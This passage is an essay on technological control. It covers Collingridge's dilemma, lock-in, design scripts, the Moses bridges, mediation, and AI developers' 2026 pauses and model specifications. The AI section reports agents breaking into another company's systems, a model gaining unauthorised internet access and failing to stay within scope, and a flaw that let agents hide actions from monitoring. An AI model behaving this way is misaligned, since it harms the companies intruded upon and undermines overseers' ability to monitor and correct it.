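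This is still an impressive degree of control, and it lasted more than two centuries. The shogunate achieved it by suppressing the competition that Dafoe's mechanism depends on. It defeated its last serious domestic enemies in 1615, then made the regional lords keep their families in the capital as hostages and spend heavily on travelling there, which left them little money for rearmament. The sea and the restrictions on foreign trade kept other powers at a distance. Lords and commoners both still had guns, but under an unspoken bargain neither used them against the other during protests, and each had reason to hold back as long as the other did.

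The arrangement ended after 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval led to the Meiji government and its programme of importing Western technology. Dafoe concludes that Japan did choose, but its choice was "time limited" by how long the Western powers left it alone.

The case supports his mechanism, with two reservations. The theory does not predict how long a society can hold out, which matters a great deal to the people living in it. A shogun who wanted peace in 1650 got it, and so did his successors for generations. It is also doubtful that Japan's decision about guns left it exposed. More matchlocks would not have stopped Perry, because Japan lacked steamships, modern artillery and the industry to produce them, and keeping its gunsmiths busy would not by itself have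 supplied these.

### AI developers in 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models are a useful modern test, because some of their leaders say development should be slower. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Dafoe means by vicarious selection, since the company adjusted its policy to the losses it expected from a pause. Only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would pause at a time, and in a close race none would.

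OpenAI nevertheless paused twice within two months. In August, after its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Its largest planned training run was also on hold until 28 August. The headline refers to the obvious worry that rivals will take advantage of such a pause.

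The second pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet in September. At the end of that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported later that month. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

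A developer can evidently stop while others carry on, but Dafoe's mechanism allows for short pauses. It implies that a group cannot keep giving up a large advantage for long, and a company is unlikely to lose much in two weeks. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other people's systems risks its reputation and its customers. These pauses therefore show that a company controls its own training, but not that it would hold back if this meant falling behind.

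Monitoring AI models would be a better test, because it is a permanent expense. The Russian magazine Profile reported OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models use. A rival that does less monitoring can use the computing power it saves for training or for serving customers. If competition is as strong as Dafoe thinks, there will be steady pressure, even from people who believe in monitoring, to make it cheaper or less thorough.

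Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the problem of acting alone in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The companies began there because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down, whereas slowing down puts it at a disadvantage unless its rivals slow down too. OpenAI's return to training in October followed the same logic, because it had made its return conditional on repairing its own security, which it could do without any agreement on pace.

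The Tokugawa government could impose restraint on every lord and send a magistrate to the gunsmiths. No authority has such power over all AI developers, so they would have to rely on something more like the bargain between lords and commoners, in which each side held back because it could see that the other did. This would be harder for AI developers because a training run inside a company is less visible than a gun fired at a crowd. On 22 October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would need better assurance,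 which is a reason to place evaluators inside the companies even though their presence does not slow development.

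## Why attempts at control come too early or too late

Even if the companies that build AI could trust one another to slow down, they would still have to decide what to change and when. The British historian of science David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that there may be no good time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, changing it is slow and expensive. He called this the dilemma of control, and many writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

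Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the problems of air pollution and lead in petrol. By the time he was writing, the problems were easy to see, but too much depended on the car for anyone to change it quickly.

### What the dilemma needs

Croy (1996) sets out Collingridge's reasoning as a formal argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and are able to change the technology. Collingridge's premises are that people cannot predict the effects of a new technology well enough to justify restricting it, and that they cannot change a mature technology without great cost and delay.

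The conclusion needs both premises. If people could predict the harms of cars, they could act early, and it would not matter that cars later become hard to change. If mature technologies stayed easy to change, people could wait for a harm to appear and then remove it. In terms of Nyholm's dimensions of control, people gain understanding only after they have lost the ability to intervene.

The two premises together do not quite establish that control must come too early or too late. Knowledge of a technology's consequences grows gradually and the power to change the technology shrinks gradually, so there may be a period when people know enough and can still act. Croy thinks many technologies, perhaps most, are in this period. He compares the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, whose consequences were much easier to forecast. To rule out such a period, a defender of Collingridge has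 to show that people lose the power to change a technology before they know enough about its consequences.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a technology's effects typically become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. The widespread use that reveals a harm therefore also makes people dependent on the technology. A trial with a hundred cars could not have shown what a million would do to a city's air. But a trial of a new drug can reveal many side effects before most patients have taken it, so the dilemma is more serious for some technologies than for others.

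The conclusion is also weaker than the claim that technology is out of control. Governments eventually took lead out of petrol, but only after people had been breathing it in for decades.

### Momentum and lock-in

Collingridge's premise about power relies on entrenchment, which occurs when so much depends on a technology that it is hard to change. Thomas Hughes, the historian of electricity supply, described how this happens in his theory of technological momentum. People can direct a young technology, but as it matures, companies, laws and trained workers come to depend on it, and it becomes much harder to steer. Hughes meant the theory as a compromise between determinists and their critics. If he is right, Pinch and Bijker's account of competing groups fits the early bicycle well, while an established electricity grid looks more like the technology that determinists describe.

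The economic historian Paul David identified three conditions that make a technology hard to replace, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* applies them to railways. The parts must fit together, people must benefit from using what others use, and the investment must be hard to reverse. The engineer George Stephenson took the gauge of his railway, the distance between the rails, from the coal tramways he had worked on near Newcastle. Later companies copied it so that trains could run onto neighbouring lines. They then replaced worn-out wagons with ones that fitted the existing track, and worn-out track with track that fitted the existing wagons. Most engineers have favoured a broader gauge, but over half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's.

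The economist Brian Arthur modelled increasing returns, in which an option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. He presented the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and developed it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two equally large groups of people choose between options A and B. One group values A at 10 and B at 8, and the other values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of an option adds 1 to its value for everybody. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever option is then worth more to them, and keep it.

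Suppose that A has four adopters and B has one, and that the next person to arrive prefers B. Option A is worth 8 + 4 = 12 to her and B only 10 + 1 = 11, so she chooses A. If *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of earlier adopters, someone who prefers B will choose A whenever

8 + *n*A > 10 + *n*B, or *n*A − *n*B > 2.

At a lead of two she is indifferent. At a lead of three everybody chooses A, so from then on the lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that one option is bound to eventually win this way.

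This can happen very early. If people who are indifferent follow their own preference, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability until one option is three ahead, which takes nine arrivals on average. An option that is ahead by *d* has a (*d* + 3)/6 chance of winning, so the option the first person chooses already has a two-in-three chance.

The model supports both of Collingridge's premises. Someone who knew everybody's preferences but not the order in which people would arrive could not predict the winner. Reversing the result also becomes more expensive with every adopter. To win back newcomers who prefer B, a government would have to offer them a subsidy greater than the lead minus two, which is more than 1 when the lead is three and more than 98 when it is a hundred. Arthur concluded that small subsidies do nothing once a market is locked in.

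In this version of the model neither option is better for everyone, so it isn't clear that lock-in does any harm. Arthur also considered a case in which it does. At first everybody values A at 10 and B at 4, but A gains 1 in value for every ten people who adopt it, and B gains 3. Each person in turn chooses A. After 40 adoptions A is worth 14, whereas B would have been worth 16 if the same people had chosen it.

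The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that a company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the money later. Arthur had excluded this by assuming that nobody owns or promotes either option. Their reply holds if the owner can foresee how valuable B will become. Puffert notes that in the cases economists have studied, people usually could not foresee this.

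### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David argued in 1985 that it won largely by chance. Its designers arranged the letters partly to stop an early kind of typewriter from jamming, and that kind soon went out of use. But typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people who knew the keyboard, and people learned it because offices had the machines. Few typists ever adopted the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, which David believed was better. Arthur called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" and repeated a report that typists were 35 per cent faster on Dvorak.

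In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They showed that the most impressive results for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimates it at about 10 per cent. Their case against David's explanation of how QWERTY won was weaker. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but did not show that any had done so in the years that mattered.

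Puffert concludes that history probably did affect which keyboard people use, but that switching now would cost more than it gained. On Liebowitz and Margolis's view, there is therefore no inefficiency to correct. Collingridge could accept this calculation and still object, because his point is that people lose the chance to make changes that would once have been cheap. But a keyboard that is a few per cent slower than it could be is weak evidence that people have lost control of anything important.

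Britain's small coal wagons are better evidence. Puffert reports a study by Scott, who found that replacing the wagons and the equipment around them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, regulations protected the owners, and the railways would have saved little until a large proportion of the wagons had been replaced. The wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and the collieries after the Second World War. Then the railways quickly replaced them. The obstacle was largely legal, and a government could remove it even though no railway company could.

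### Decisions that are easy to correct

Most attempts to escape the dilemma have been attempts to improve prediction. Collingridge thought they would fail because he believed, like the philosopher Karl Popper, that people cannot avoid error. He recommended making "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and correcting it costs little.

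Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes how Collingridge studied cases including nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. He found that long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure make a technology inflexible. A country with many small power stations can close a dangerous one much more easily than a country that relies on two or three giant ones. Collingridge also explained how planners can create the demand they predict. Energy planners fear shortages, so they forecast generous growth and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more electricity, which seems to confirm the forecast.

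Croy objects that following this advice requires the predictions Collingridge wanted to avoid. Flexibility costs money, so a developer must decide how much to buy. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew it would be a problem. Collingridge held that people can judge how flexible a system is without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy answers that they still cannot tell whether the flexibility is worth its price. He adds that a less flexible approach may be better when a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS. He asks only that some of the options under development be corrigible.

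Collingridge's advice still requires some prediction, as Croy rightly points out, but it requires less. People need much less foresight to see that a giant dam will be hard to remove than to see everything it will do to a river.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say in decisions about it, but did not explain how to identify them or how those with little power could influence the outcome. A mistake may do little harm to a factory's owner and great harm to the people who live next to it, so whether a decision is corrigible depends partly on whose harm one counts. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to require large, urgent ones.

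### The AI Act and GPT-4o

The law professor Shen Wei argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers revise the technology rapidly, its workings are opaque, and it spreads across many sectors. Shen adds that rivalry between states makes it harder for regulators to learn from one another.

The history of the European Union's AI Act supports the premise about knowledge. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and based most of its duties on an AI system's purpose, such as selecting job applicants. ChatGPT, which has no single purpose, came out in November 2022. Legislators then added duties for general-purpose models, and the act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission had not foreseen how important such models would become, but legislators found out in the kind of middle period that Croy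 had in mind, when they could still change the draft.

The act was to take effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices a year later. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these deadlines, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

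One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were not ready, so the delay does not prove that AI was already too entrenched to regulate. The dilemma leaves out this kind of delay, in which legislators know about a harm and have the power to act but still need years to work out exactly what to require. The delay could also increase entrenchment, because employers have another sixteen months to install recruitment systems that they may later have to replace. The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026. Legislators could act faster on these harms, probably because they were obvious and a ban is simpler to write than a technical standard.

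OpenAI's attempt to withdraw a model in August 2025 tests the premise about power more directly. When the company launched GPT-5, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had become attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Removing GPT-4o was technically easy, but about fifteen months of use had made the removal unpopular. This is a mild form of entrenchment, since OpenAI chose to give way and could still retire the model later with more warning. The decision to remove it was also corrigible, because OpenAI still had the model and could bring it back almost at once.

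### Software that one company can update

A company that runs software on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which nobody could do with the cars of 1980. This considerably weakens the premise about power. In Arthur's 1983 model, each person's version stays as it was on the day she chose it. With central updates, every user gets the new version, so the provider can repair a product without persuading anyone to switch. A government that wants a chatbot changed also has to deal with only one company, whereas Britain's coal wagons had many owners.

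Central updates do less about other causes of entrenchment. When a model changes, programs that businesses have built around it may stop working properly. People can object to losing even a free-standing chatbot, as users of GPT-4o did. A provider that keeps improving the leading product also makes it harder for rivals to catch up, so users may find it increasingly hard to leave a product that the provider can easily change. And a developer cannot recall copies of a model that it has let people download and run themselves.

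Frequent updates can also make the problem of knowledge worse. Researchers who spend two years studying how a chatbot affects children's writing may finish to find that the children are using a very different model. A provider can detect a crash within minutes and some kinds of misuse within days, but a harm that develops slowly may not be discovered until the version that caused it has been replaced. In such cases, the provider could easily correct its mistake, but nobody would yet know what the mistake was.

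## What designers can and cannot settle in advance

An update changes what a product can do, but users still decide how to use it, and designers have to predict this. Designers can also try to steer users by making the intended use easy and other uses awkward or impossible. Sociologists and philosophers of technology disagree about how much control this gives designers.

### Scripts

In her chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich argues that designers build a "script" into objects. They imagine users with particular skills, tastes and motives, and give the object a form that suits those users. Like a film script, the object sets out who is to do what, and where. One person cannot drive in a labourer's stake with a single point, for example, so its design presupposes two people.

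Her main example is a lighting kit that a government agency commissioned for developing countries, partly to create a market for French solar cells. The kit consisted of a solar panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. The designers wanted it to work under all circumstances, so they tried to keep people from tampering with it. They chose watertight batteries and non-standard plugs, and left out a separate switch because people might have used it to get into the circuit. They also kept the wires short, since longer ones would have reduced the kit's performance.

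When Akrich followed the kits to Africa, she found that installers could not adapt them to rooms of different sizes. Users could not buy new tubes or batteries outside the capital. The only switch was on the lamp, which was usually out of reach. The contractor forbade people to call a local electrician and said he would come twice a year to make repairs.

The script made the kit hard to tamper with, but the same features made it hard to use, and Akrich thought the main danger was that nobody would use it at all. Each decision had seemed reasonable to designers whose customers were the agency giving the kits away and the government receiving them. The people who would use the lamps had no part in the negotiations. A script can therefore give designers control over one goal while undermining another that matters more.

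### Work that people hand to things

The French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, described how people delegate work to things. His example is a door in Paris that visitors kept leaving open in winter. The building's managers could pay a porter, who might fall asleep, or try to train every visitor to close the door. They could also fit a spring, which closes it every time. Latour recommends measuring what a device does by imagining what people would have to do if it were not there. Without a hinge, they would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again whenever someone went through.

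Delegating a task to a device also places demands on its users. A strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to pass through quickly and keep their distance from one another. Newcomers who haven't learned to do this get bloody noses. Latour borrows Akrich's word "prescription" for the behaviour that a device requires of people. A hydraulic closer is gentler because it stores the energy of each visitor's push and releases it slowly.

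His other example is a car that sounds an alarm until the driver fastens the seat belt. Latour ignores the alarm for twenty seconds, then gives in. Engineers could go further and prevent the car from starting until the belt is fastened, but a driver could then have a mechanic disconnect the sensor. The engineers could respond with a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. Each time, the designers' control depends on whether drivers can find a way around the device that is less trouble than wearing the belt.

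Latour concludes that the car, its engineers and the police together make him moral. This is an exaggeration, since a driver who looks for a mechanic to disconnect the sensor has the same morals as before. But the engineers only wanted people to wear seat belts, and a device can achieve that without changing anyone's mind. Things can also change what their users perceive and value, which philosophers call mediation, but the door and the alarm work without it.

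### Two ways for an artefact to be political

Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and distinguishes two ways artefacts can have political properties. First, the design or arrangement of a technology can settle an issue in a community. Second, a technology can require a particular kind of political relationship, or at least be strongly compatible with one.

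Nuclear power is an example of the second kind. On Winner's view, a society cannot run nuclear plants without a powerful authority to control them. If he is right, the designers of a nuclear plant have less control over its politics than the designers of a road. Changing a detail of the plant would not remove the need for this authority, so the choice that matters would be whether to use nuclear power at all.

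Akrich objected that even a technology with marked political implications works only if people accept the roles it gives them. In the Ivory Coast, village elders traditionally allocated land according to need. The authorities made electrification conditional on a fixed division between private and public land, which would give the state individual owners to deal with directly. But they still had to persuade villagers to take part. This is a good objection where people can refuse a technology, as the villagers could by not connecting their houses, but it has less force against one that affects people who never use it, such as a nuclear plant upwind of them.

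Winner illustrated the first kind with Cyrus McCormick's factory in Chicago, which made harvesting machines. In the 1880s the factory installed new moulding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000. They produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and the factory abandoned them after three years. But unskilled workers could operate them, so the owner could dismiss the skilled workers who had organised a union, which destroyed the union. The owner evidently got what he wanted, but he was the machines' buyer, and we learn little from this case about what their designers intended.

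Another of his cases shows how much a design can settle without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass, and tougher tomatoes that could survive it. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the dispute concluded that the developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. So although the harvester is good evidence that designs affect who has power, it doesn't show that designers control that effect.

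### The Long Island bridges

Winner's argument therefore needs a case in which a designer built a political purpose into an artefact and the artefact achieved it. His best-known example is the work of Robert Moses, who directed the building of roads and parks in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Winner wrote that about two hundred overpasses on Long Island were very low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too little for buses twelve feet tall. Citing Robert Caro's biography of Moses, he said that Moses had specified low bridges to keep buses off his parkways, landscaped roads for cars. Poor and Black people, who normally used public transport, would find it hard to reach his public park at Jones Beach.

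In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) traced the evidence for this motive to two people Caro had interviewed. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, was the source for the instruction to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred the purpose from its design, so only Shapiro's account is testimony about what Moses wanted.

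Joerges also offered other explanations. American parkways excluded buses and lorries anyway, with apparently only one exception at the time, and higher bridges would have cost considerably more. He added that people could also reach the beaches by Long Island's railway or its dense network of ordinary roads. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, mentions a bus company's summer 1937 timetable with several daily services from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach.

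In *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, the planning scholar Thomas Campanella (2017) tested the story by measuring 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway and comparing them with 20 on three slightly older parkways in the region. Average clearance was 2.73 metres on the Southern State, 3.08 on the Hutchinson River Parkway and 3.13 on the Saw Mill River Parkway, according to his figures as quoted in The Daily Parker's *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017). He concluded that Shapiro appeared to be right.

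The measurements support Shapiro, because a general ban on buses cannot explain why Moses's bridges were lower than others built under similar rules, but they do not rule out cost as the reason. They also raise a difficulty for Winner's version. Twelve feet is 3.66 metres, so by these averages a bus of that height would not have fitted under a typical bridge on the other two parkways either. Moses could have kept such buses out with bridges as high as those.

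The 1937 timetable weakens the example more than the doubts about motive do. If buses took people to Jones Beach by other roads, the bridges at most slowed their journey, whatever Moses intended. Joerges adds that Jones Beach nevertheless remained largely white, and he thinks there were many reasons for this.

The bridges still matter despite the ban on buses, because a later government could lift the ban by passing a law but would have to rebuild the bridges before buses could use the road. In Nyholm's terms, a bridge gives the builder more robust control than a rule does, because the bridge still works after a change of government. Winner's general point that people can build a decision into a physical structure therefore holds, even if his account of the beach is wrong.

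In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, Joerges said that his case did not rest on Moses's intentions and that his own version of the story was also open to challenge. He doubted Winner's claims about any artefact, and proposed looking for the power of things in the words of those who speak for them. This goes too far, because a flight of steps stops a person in a wheelchair whatever anyone says about it. Winner himself used such barriers as an example of exclusion that resulted mostly from neglect. Words mattered later, when disabled people campaigned for a remedy in the 1970s and designers began to rebuild what had kept them out.

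### The designer fallacy

The American philosopher Don Ihde (2008), in *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, denied that designers can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. He called the belief that they can the "designer fallacy", echoing the "intentional fallacy", literary critics' term for the mistake of treating an author's intention as the standard for what a text means. On Ihde's view, technologies are "multistable", meaning that the same artefact can have several established uses, each with its own skills and surroundings. This is a stronger claim than that people can improvise uses for an artefact, such as propping a door open with a dictionary.

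Thomas Edison expected offices to use the phonograph for dictation, but people mostly used it for music. Residents can also find new uses for a building. The architects of Haussmann's Paris gave apartment blocks separate back stairs to keep servants away from their employers. Latour observes in Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022) that the architects never anticipated that students would later use these stairs. Users of Minitel, a French computer network, similarly turned an information service into a place to chat.

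Latour also concludes that it is difficult to infer a designer's intention from a design. Koppelman overlooked this difficulty when he measured Moses's bridges and inferred his intention from their height. He may have been right about Moses, but a low bridge can result from prejudice, thrift or a taste for rustic stonework, and its height alone is not enough to tell which. Latour has no doubt that Moses meant to exclude lorries, because this aim was written in the plans.

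Ihde also used archery as an example. English archers shot a longbow on foot, while Mongol archers shot a short, curved bow from horseback. This is weaker evidence than the back stairs because the bows were different. Each bowmaker may have known the local way of fighting and successfully designed for it.

The examples have another weakness. Historians tend to write about inventions that people used in unexpected ways, and rarely about the many that people used as intended. Such examples can refute the claim that designers always determine use, but they cannot show how often designers fail to do so. Design also limited the unexpected uses. People could play music on Edison's phonograph only because he had designed it to record and reproduce sound. Edison also kept some control over the phonograph after his guess about its use proved wrong, since his company went on to sell musical recordings.

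### When a designer's intention succeeds

The Dutch philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas describe what designers intend more precisely. They argue that a designer develops a use plan as well as an object. *Developing Plans of Use* defines a plan as an ordered series of considered actions for reaching a goal, and a use plan as one in which some of the actions involve the artefact. The use plan for a kettle includes filling it, switching it on and waiting, and the designer assumes that the user has water and electricity and wants hot water.

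This makes it possible to say exactly when an intention about use succeeds. Four conditions have to hold:

- the plan works, so that someone who carries out the actions in the circumstances the designer assumed will reliably reach the goal;
- users learn the plan, whether from instructions, other people or the look of the object;
- users have that goal, as well as the skills and the other things the plan requires, and are in circumstances of the assumed kind;
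- users carry out the plan.

Designers have most control over the first condition, some over the second, and much less over the last two. The lighting kit failed on the third condition because its plan depended on a supply of tubes and batteries that existed only in the capital. Latour's driver knows the plan for the seat belt but does not share its goal. The students on the back stairs had no employer to avoid, but they had a plan of their own, and the stairs still led to their rooms.

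A use can depart from the designer's plan and still be rational. Someone who opens a paint tin with a screwdriver follows a plan that works, although it is not the manufacturer's. If she teaches it to others, she has done part of a designer's job. We can therefore accept Ihde's examples without concluding that designers' intentions do not matter. Most people never work out a plan for themselves, and the one that comes with the product is usually the easiest to learn.

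A barrier such as a low bridge, by contrast, stops a bus even if the driver does not know the builder's plan or share his goal. Designers can therefore settle what people cannot do with an object more easily than what they will do with it. Even then, they settle only what happens at the barrier, since the driver can take another road, just as the car owner can find a mechanic.

*Developing Plans of Use* presents its analysis as a rational reconstruction, which describes how a rational designer would reason and leaves out how erratically real design often proceeds. The reconstruction is a good standard for judging whether an intention has succeeded, but it does not estimate how often that happens.

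### AI models without a single use plan

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single use plan. Its developer can explain how to type a request, but the user chooses the goal, which might be to summarise a contract or to have company. Businesses also build products on these models and write their own use plans. For example, a firm might turn a model into a tutor that helps pupils write essays, but a pupil might have the tutor write the essays instead.

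Asking whether such a model is used as its developer intended makes sense only for particular plans, not for its use as a whole. The tutor fulfils the firm's intention when a pupil uses it to learn, but not when another pupil hands in its output, even if both typed the same words.

Developers can still put up barriers by training a model to refuse certain requests. But a bridge only has to sort vehicles by height, while a chatbot often has to sort requests by purpose, which it cannot see. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask which medicines are dangerous in combination, and the chatbot cannot refuse the poisoner without also refusing the nurse.

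Developers therefore also try to script the system itself. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave, including when considerations conflict. The Model Spec, for example, generally ranks the instructions of a business that builds on a model above those of the business's customers. The companies use these documents to guide training, hoping the model will act suitably even when nobody foresaw a user's plan.

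Akrich's scripts are mainly about how designers try to shape users' conduct through the form of an object, whereas a behaviour document is mainly about what the artefact does. It resembles the instructions for a porter more than the design of a door spring. Once installed, the spring needs maintenance but no interpretation. A porter can deal with a visitor whom the instructions do not cover, but his employer depends on his judgement. Latour remarks that a porter who has been reliable for two months may still fail on the sixty-second day. Developers who script a model with general principles gain the porter's flexibility but also take on some of his unreliability. Because training can have unexpected results, they also have to test whether the model's behaviour matches the document.

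### How closely models follow the documents

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested the documents, which it calls model specifications, together with the models. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that each required a model to put one value ahead of another. For example, a manager might ask for help announcing redundancies, where a completely frank letter would be less kind. The researchers measured how far the responses of twelve leading models disagreed and checked for violations of a specification.

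Violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent in the scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. The researchers attribute this to faults in the specifications. Some principles contradict each other, so a model cannot satisfy both. Others can be read in more than one way, or are too coarse to distinguish a good response from a mediocre one. The researchers also found that different families of models consistently favoured different values, even when their training objectives were similar, so where a specification leaves a question open, something else in how a model was made determines its response.

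The figures do not measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use, because they only compare two rates. If models violated a specification in 1 per cent of the other scenarios, they would do so in 5 to 13 per cent of the contested ones. If they did so in 4 per cent of the other scenarios, the rate in the contested ones would be 20 to 52 per cent. The researchers also chose scenarios that force a conflict between values, and many everyday requests, such as correcting a spelling mistake, involve none.

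Disagreement between models is also an imperfect sign of a fault in a specification. Two companies may want different things from their models, and then the models should disagree. Disagreement between models meant to follow the same specification is better evidence, because either at least one model has departed from the text or the text allows both answers.

The twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow instructions more closely. But this would not fix a specification that contradicts itself, since no model can follow two incompatible instructions. The study recommends that developers use the scenarios with the most disagreement to find passages that need clarifying. Developers can then decide whether the manager's letter should be frank or kind, instead of leaving that to what the model learned in training.

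## How digital systems change the people who use them

A product works as its designer planned only if people have the goal it serves, and they do not always have that goal before they start using it. A woman may open a video app to find a recipe and still be watching an hour later because the app has made her curious about a quarrel between two cooks. She is getting what she now wants, but it is less clear that she controls how she spends her evening.

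Akrich's scripts concern what designers assume about users. Mediation, by contrast, is the way a technology in use shapes what its users perceive, do and value, whether or not a designer planned it.

### Four relations between people and technology

Ihde distinguished four relations in which mediation happens, and *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material* (2021) gives a short formula for each. The brackets group things that belong together in the person's experience, and the arrow points to what she attends to.

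- **Embodiment**, (I–technology) → world. The person perceives or acts through the device and hardly notices it. People look through their glasses, and someone who walks with a cane feels the pavement at its tip.
- **Hermeneutic**, I → (technology–world). The person reads the device to learn about the world. Someone who looks at a thermometer learns that it is freezing outside without feeling cold.
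- **Alterity**, I → technology (–world). The person deals with the device as if it were another party, as people do with cash machines and robots.
- **Background**, I (–technology/world). The device affects her surroundings while she pays it no attention, as central heating does.

A single activity can move from one relation to another. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes how skilled typists stop noticing the keyboard and seem to think straight into text, which is embodiment. When they use a voice assistant instead, they talk to something that answers back. The article predicts that AI will end up in the background, affecting what people do without anyone addressing it. That shift would matter for control, because people can contradict something that talks to them but can hardly contradict something they don't notice. A social media feed already combines two of the relations.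 Its reader interprets the posts to learn what is happening in the world, while the software that chose and ordered them works in the background.

### The ultrasound scan

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek extended Ihde's account to moral decisions. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) examined the two scans that Dutch clinics then offered in every pregnancy. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, was used to establish the age of the fetus and estimate the risk of Down's syndrome, based partly on the thickness of a fold in the neck. The second, at 20 weeks, could reveal defects while abortion was still an option, since it was legal under certain conditions until the 24th week.

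People's relation to an ultrasound scanner is hermeneutic, since it turns reflected sound into a picture they have to interpret. Verbeek argues that the picture influences how they see the fetus. An 11-week fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long but looks as big as a newborn baby on the screen. It also appears to float free, with no sign of the mother's body around it. Parents may learn its sex and start calling it by name. All this encourages them to think of the fetus as a person, while the measurements and risk figures encourage them to think of it as a patient.

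Verbeek thinks it matters more that the scan makes the parents responsible for a decision. Expectant couples must now choose whether to have the scan and what to do about the result. Refusing it is also a choice, and a conspicuous one where most couples accept. Even parents who only want to know the due date may find themselves trying to read the practitioner's face.

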